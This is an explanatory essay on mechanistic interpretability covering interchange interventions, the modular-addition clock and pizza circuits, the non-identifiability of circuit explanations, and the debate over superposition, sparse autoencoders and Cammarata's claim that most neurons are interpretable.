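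Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations $h$ in a network store whether the left pair matches. In the input AABC, only the left pair matches, and in DEFF, only the right pair does. The correct output for both is "no". The researcher copies $h$ from the DEFF run into the AABC run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should go on as if neither pair matched, and output "yes". Neither input produces "yes" by itself, so the network's correct answers alone give no particular reason to expect this result.

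For a network $N$ and an algorithm $A$ with an internal variable $v$, the condition is that for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$N\bigl(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')\bigr) = A\bigl(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\bigr)$$

If you run both on $x$ and replace the internal value with the one it would have had on $x'$, the outputs should agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and lower scores let researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The value can be a pattern spread across many neurons, provided the researcher specifies how to read and overwrite it.

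### A clock with 113 hours

The small transformer studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is probably the best-understood neural network. It learned to add hours on a clock with 113 hours. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

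They found that it adds by rotating around circles. Each circle has a frequency

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is a whole number. Adding 1 to a number moves it $k$/113 of a full turn. The network's first table of weights turns $a$ into its position on the circle, $\cos w_k a$ and $\sin w_k a$, and does the same for $b$. (The rest of the derivation drops the subscript on $w$.)

The attention heads and neurons then combine the two positions into the position of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

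$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally the network has to score every possible answer $c$. It uses one more identity:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

For a given $c$, the values of $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed, so they can be weights. This last step is therefore only a weighted sum.

If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so at every frequency the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the maximum. For a wrong answer the cosine is always lower, but the gap can be too small for reliable addition. At $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high or too low has a cosine of 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn.

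So the network adds up the cosines for several frequencies. The trained network relied on five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k = 35$, the answer that is 8 off scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, the answer that is 8 off scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores above about 2.6. These five numbers are not special. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some of them a head start.

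The mathematics shows only that a network could add in this way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence that this one does, starting with the waves. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. In addition, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

They then removed parts of the network and measured the damage by the loss on pairs that the network had not seen in training. Loss is near zero when a network is confident and right, and about 4.7 when it guesses evenly among 113 answers. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

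- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%.
- The step from neurons to output scores uses ten patterns of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten patterns halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.
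- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

The second result is especially convincing. If the explanation had left out something important, deleting everything it didn't mention should have made the network perform worse.

The explanation also showed why the network's accuracy on new pairs rose so suddenly during training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much earlier versions relied on them. They found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

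This took a lot of manual work even though the task needs only a single circuit, and 79 neurons still didn't fit the formulas well. Nanda and colleagues expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can perform the same task with perfect accuracy but work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. The other had fixed attention, which always gave every token an equal share. It also placed the numbers on circles but combined them in a different way, called the Pizza.

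A 12-hour clock can illustrate the Pizza algorithm, which starts by finding the point halfway between two numbers on the rim. For 1 and 5, and for 2 and 4, that point lies towards 3 from the centre. For 7 and 11, it lies towards 9, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

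The method fails for numbers that are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The score for an answer $c$ contains the weakness explicitly:

$$\bigl|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\bigr|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. When they cut that network down to one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and it failed at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91% right, since pairs that are opposite on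 one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The networks probably differ because each design makes a different method easy. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the input, which attention does easily. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to produce with neurons that output zero for negative inputs. Zhong and colleagues then built networks between the two designs, with attention that was partly fixed. As they made the attention less fixed, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some networks may mix the two. Only 34% of all the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out their methods at the time.

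Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons instead of single ones, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which several pieces of partial information about a number together determine it.

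The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm includes. If the description is "use several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer", the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. But someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs a more detailed description, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

### Several explanations for one network

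Two networks with different methods are not a problem for mechanistic interpretability, as long as researchers can tell which is which. It would be more serious if a single network had several conflicting explanations and the tests couldn't choose between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that this is the case. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations are identifiable in the same sense. Their argument has four premises:

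1. A mechanistic explanation specifies an algorithm and where in the network it runs.
2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes their tests. Either a circuit reproduces the network's outputs and its activations fit a series of logical steps, or an algorithm matches the network under swaps of internal values.
3. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they specify different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places.
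4. For a single network, many conflicting explanations pass the tests perfectly.

It follows that passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

Méloux and colleagues tested the fourth premise on networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network can compute this in many ways. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether they aren't both 1, and output 1 if both conditions hold, or it could compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds.

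"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tested every possible circuit within a network that computes XOR and found 85 that still computed it perfectly by themselves. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The paper also worked in the other direction, starting from the algorithm and testing two of 56 candidate algorithms. Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

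As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, but didn't eliminate the problem of multiple explanations.

The third premise is easier to attack. In the loan network, "changing A reverses the refusal" and "changing B reverses the refusal" are both true, because the network has two routes to approval. Some of the 85 circuits may likewise be spare routes inside one network rather than rival accounts of it. This reply doesn't work for the 535.8 labellings, which assign different computations to the same neurons. But some of those may come from insisting on yes-or-no labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 counts as "on", and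 an AND gate if only 2 does. Both labels fit, but "adds its inputs" is a better description than either.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but less so for a regulator who wants to know what a lender's model really did. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out either. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out, as the full theory of causal abstraction does.

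Causal abstraction has a similar problem, however. Someone has to choose how to read the algorithm's variables off the activations, and the theory places no limit on how complicated that reading can be. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. They also showed it in practice with a standard exercise for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". With a sufficiently complicated reading, a simple algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights. Such models can't do the task at all, so the match came from the reading rather than the network.

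When readings were limited to weighted sums, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This is a reason to trust a match only if the reading is simple. But there is evidence that networks store some things in more complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Méloux and colleagues studied only toy networks. They acknowledge this limitation, but reply that anyone who dismisses the result for this reason would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. Later work suggests that it doesn't disappear entirely. The company Goodfire had found that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In a second study, Yavuz investigated how many neurons such a change needs. The study used models from three families and two-step questions,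 such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this moved the model's preference to the intermediate answer, for example from "Paris" to "France".

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was surer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. So the claim that "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can be true and still greatly overstate how much any particular neuron matters.

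### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" has no strict definition. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a piece of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are either parts of the network, such as attention heads or blocks of neurons, or features, which are properties that the network represents in its activations. Its edges carry information between the nodes. This description doesn't specify which piece of the graph to pick. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more formal definition, which requires a causal graph that leads from the input to the network's output, but some trivial circuit always satisfies this definition.

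In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a practical definition of a circuit as a sparse set of parts and connections that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. They admit that the circuit found depends on the search method. To see how much, they ran one automatic method on a simple copying task in five language models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The method tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. The runs produced 75 circuits, which differed by word frequency and even between repeated runs on the same kind of words.

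The differences were superficial. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits helped with common words too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they ran them on small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference.

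They also found that many studies, when scoring a circuit, keep every outgoing connection of its parts, not just the connections the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look nearly complete when much of the computation happens outside it.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, rejects the idea that different circuits are just versions of one mechanism. Mahale imagined two competent auditors who each use a circuit to document the same model for a regulator. Using GPT-2 small and the task about who gets the mango, Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, what to put in place of a removed activation, and how to score the result. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their agreement in function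 was barely above chance. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour came from and how widely it was spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement put the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common put it in the late layers.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Some of Mahale's scores test whether a circuit is sufficient and others whether it is necessary, and these tests give different answers even in the loan network. But the choice of score can't explain all the disagreement, since 59% of pairs still differed with the score held fixed. With circuit size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% differed, compared with 38% for random circuits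 of the same size. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but not enough for two auditors to rely on getting the same answer. The study covers one small model and one task.

Mahale suggests accepting a circuit as evidence only if the most common statement covers at least 80% of the reasonable settings. Here it covered 41%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it. Such a guarantee would help with the kind of instability that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, but an auditor would still have to choose what to replace a removed activation with and how to score the result.

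## Which parts of a network carry meaning

A circuit explains a decision only if someone can say what its parts respond to. In the loan network, "signs of trouble" was a fair name for neuron A, but neuron B was hard to name at all. Large networks have both kinds of neuron. The most famous hard-to-name example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that Olah's group studied for years. It responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

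A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If neuron 55 responds to both cats and cars, nobody can tell from a circuit diagram which of the two a connection through it carries information about. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a major limitation of the group's project, recognised at the time. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

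### Three features in two neurons

The activations of two neurons are two numbers, so they mark a point in a plane. Suppose a network has only two neurons for keeping track of three features, "cat", "car" and "tree". It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

$$u_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad u_{\text{tree}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

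The network records what is in a picture by adding the arrows of the features present. A later layer detects a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, using that feature's arrow as the weights. For two arrows of length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1/2 at 120 degrees.

| In the picture | The two activations | Readouts for cat, car, tree | After a cut at zero |
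|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the two wrong readouts are negative, so setting negative values to zero removes the errors. When two are present, the later layer recovers the right features at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, so the network records none of them.

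This kind of packing works if the three features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57%, and the network would probably perform better if it represented two features with one neuron each and dropped the third.

Someone who studied only the first neuron would see it take the value 1 for cats and −1/2 for both cars and trees, and would call it polysemantic.

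Small networks do learn to pack features this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a network with 30 neurons to remember 400 features. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network gave 30 of them a neuron each and mostly failed on the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to fit four features into three neurons, and then three into two, which is the triangle above.

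It is harder to show that large networks also use superposition, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two features as directions at right angles to each other, but turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron would respond to both features, even though the network has as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere with each other. So the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not by itself prove superposition.

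### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use overlapping directions, researchers have to find them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes a list of activations $x$ from the original network and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU is the cut at zero. The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder, on the right, holds a direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its number in $f$ and adds up the results, which should come out close to the original activations. Training minimises

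$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using the dictionary, which pushes most of the numbers in $f$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could dodge the charge by making the numbers tiny and the directions long.)

After this procedure, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. A careful researcher then checks whether the guess predicts the feature's activation on new inputs. Because the label is based on a sample of inputs, usually those with the strongest activations, it may be a poor guide to weak activations or to the feature's effect on the output.

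The early results caused excitement. In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of them far easier to label than the neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature for "God", and recalls that tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its commercial Claude models, and let the public talk to a version with that feature held at an artificially high level. The podcast Cognitive Revolution credits this demonstration with giving listeners a feel for what such features do. The same year, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into simpler features, and also found detectors for curves that no individual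 neuron seemed to cover.

### What the dictionaries leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a network's activations exactly. One way to measure how much the error matters is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the language model predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) converts this drop in performance into an equivalent reduction in training compute. With one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer, a model usually predicted no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits would require autoencoders at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

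Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in a model are the most expensive. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that compute was a good yardstick but wanted a second one for how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda pointed out that the conversion is difficult because it needs the right scaling curve for each model, and guessed that the tool could be useful anyway. (How useful it has been for practical tasks is a separate matter.)

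The dictionary's size also affects which features it contains. In Anthropic's 2023 work, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and a larger dictionary had three. The extra features may just add harmless detail, like counties on a map of a country, but they can also be products of the loss formula, as in the cat, car and tree example.

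Suppose the dictionary for those two neurons has six entries. Three point along the arrows for cat, car and tree, and three point halfway between them, where the sums of pairs lie. An entry with direction $u$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\,u \cdot x - 1)$. Every picture with one or two features then activates exactly one entry, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. The penalty is $\lambda$, whereas describing a cat and a car by their two true features would give a penalty of $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which "cat and car" is a separate feature, even though the network stores only three features and makes the pairs by addition.

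The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it as well as on the model. When Goodfire trained one on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, it tried several datasets and found that a collection of a million chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that some interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of brain activity from the standard analysis. The paper lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can fail this way. One possible reason is that the text itself has a sparse structure, which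 a random network largely preserves. If so, a feature that fires on French words may reflect the structure of French more than anything in the network. Features found in trained networks may still be real, but a good label alone is weak evidence that a feature came from training.

Some features may also need more than one direction. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses a newer method that finds small groups of directions. In vision models, it represents "rabbit" with a few dimensions, in which the ears and the face occupy different places. An ordinary sparse autoencoder finds only single directions, so it would need many separate entries to cover such a group.

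*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out what researchers gave up when they turned to learned features. Reading neurons directly requires no second model. It identifies actual parts of the network, which researchers can remove to see what changes, and they can repeat the reading on another version of the same network. These would be considerable advantages if neurons were readable after all.

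### The cat and car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, studied InceptionV1 with Olah and helped make the case for superposition, but he withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the canonical examples and that a network's own neurons and circuits are the right things to study. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

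Under the new interpretation, neuron 55 detects a V shape rather than cats or cars. 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, says that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The report attributes the old mistake to feature visualization, in which a program gradually alters an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron's response depended on them. Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. Flames and fireboats are good evidence for the V because they are unrelated to cats or cars.

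The other canonical example is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the car stored as a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, the team traced the circuit again, cut connections to see what changed, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical, as many dogs and cars in photographs are. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

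Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easily interpretable, and the deep layers still came out messy when Cammarata retrained the original design. He blames faults in the architecture that later designs fixed for other reasons. With those fixes and the same training data and model size, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

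For language models, the change looks just as dramatic. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of its small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In 2026 Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and estimated that:

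- about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though they often have minor sidelines connected with it;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, because the neuron multiplies two weighted sums together instead of simply cutting one off at zero. The two signs can mean different things, and each is called a pole.

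Cammarata cautions that the audits behind these figures are preliminary and that the result depends on how many weak activations the rater includes, since these usually bring in more loosely related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The result also depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. He says he doesn't think a single score is very important and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

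The jump from 1.7% to 90% also doesn't measure progress on one problem, because the two projects studied different models with different tools and definitions of success. Some of the gain may come from a looser standard, although Cammarata gives a case where the old tools were clearly at fault. A neuron that responded to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated texts, but in many of them it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

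### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one feature and extends to related ones during training. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

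Superposition and recursive generalization give different reasons why features share a neuron. In superposition, two features can share one because they rarely occur together, so their meanings are irrelevant and a different grouping would have worked nearly as well. In recursive generalization, related steps connect everything the neuron does. If the groupings are arbitrary, researchers have to separate the features before they can study the network, but if they are not, researchers can explain a strange neuron by finding the connection they missed.

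高 describes an illustration in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. A person can find a link between almost any two things, so this kind of explanation is convincing only if someone has watched the neuron acquire the associations in order, as Cammarata says he has done, or has predicted a new one before looking for it.

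高 reports a more direct test, in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer. The ten neurons were readable but broad. One "curves and rings" neuron, for example, replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

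This is good evidence against the simplest version of superposition, but superposition also predicts little packing in that layer. It is an early layer that detects common shapes such as curves and circles, which appear in almost every photograph. The cat, car and tree example shows that packing helps only when features are rare, and Anthropic's 30-neuron network didn't pack features that were always present. A fairer test would squeeze a layer that represents thousands of rare things, such as dog breeds or the names of minor politicians.

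The curve detectors from 2024 show that combinations of neurons can carry information that no single neuron has, but they also don't show that the network packs unrelated things together. A curve halfway between two angles would slightly activate the detectors on both sides, and a sparse autoencoder could list that pattern as a new feature even without such packing.

### Evidence from language models

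Like Cammarata, other researchers went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported in January that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate a whole block of neurons instead of copying its activations. Many of the features these second networks learned matched a single neuron in the original network. For these features, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature would fire, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

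Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether a researcher examines what makes it fire or what it does when it fires. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the token's running vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if the researcher considers only those two topics, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name "John".

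Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So individual neurons can be readable even when no single neuron contains a given fact.

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token through only a few of the available groups of neurons, or "experts". Tigges and colleagues asked three questions about the neurons in those groups.

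They began with how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Then they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct jobs. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly important. Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions:

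- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The figure covers strong activations only.
- The agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

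The third result is the most impressive, because a description that only sounded right would be unlikely to produce record activations. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, since most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they make their strongest claims about high activations.

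Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small is also open to question, for the reason Bushnaq gave about sparse autoencoders. In a good model, a small rise can cancel out a lot of training. The figure also came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

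| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. But Goodfire also left intact an extra expert that processes every token, and inneratom-ai puts the share kept at about 18% when that expert is included. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens, so each neuron received only a narrow range of them. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

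testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the choice of text. A label that works on ordinary documents may fail on the inputs that people most want to understand. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple minimum standard, which is that an explanation should tell a person more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

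### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

Reactions to the essay ranged from one researcher's "major moment in scientific history" to open irritation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the main objections. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was not a full solution and that researchers still did not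 know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint about a hunch was fair in October, and the follow-up paper partly addresses it. His other complaint still holds, because understanding a single neuron is far from enough to understand the whole model.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since they describe different things. A label summarises what one neuron does in a few words, but leaves out most of what the neuron's thousands of weights determine, including exactly how strongly it responds and how its output combines with that of other neurons. Nanda and colleagues could explain the network that adds on a 113-hour clock because they had a formula for most of the neurons and also knew how the neurons' outputs added up to an answer. Even with perfect labels, a person following the largest Gemma model through a single token would have to work out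 how some 286,000 neurons fit together, by inneratom-ai's count. Hilton's number shouldn't be taken as a measurement, because there is no agreed unit of understanding and a different way of counting could easily change it by a factor of a hundred.

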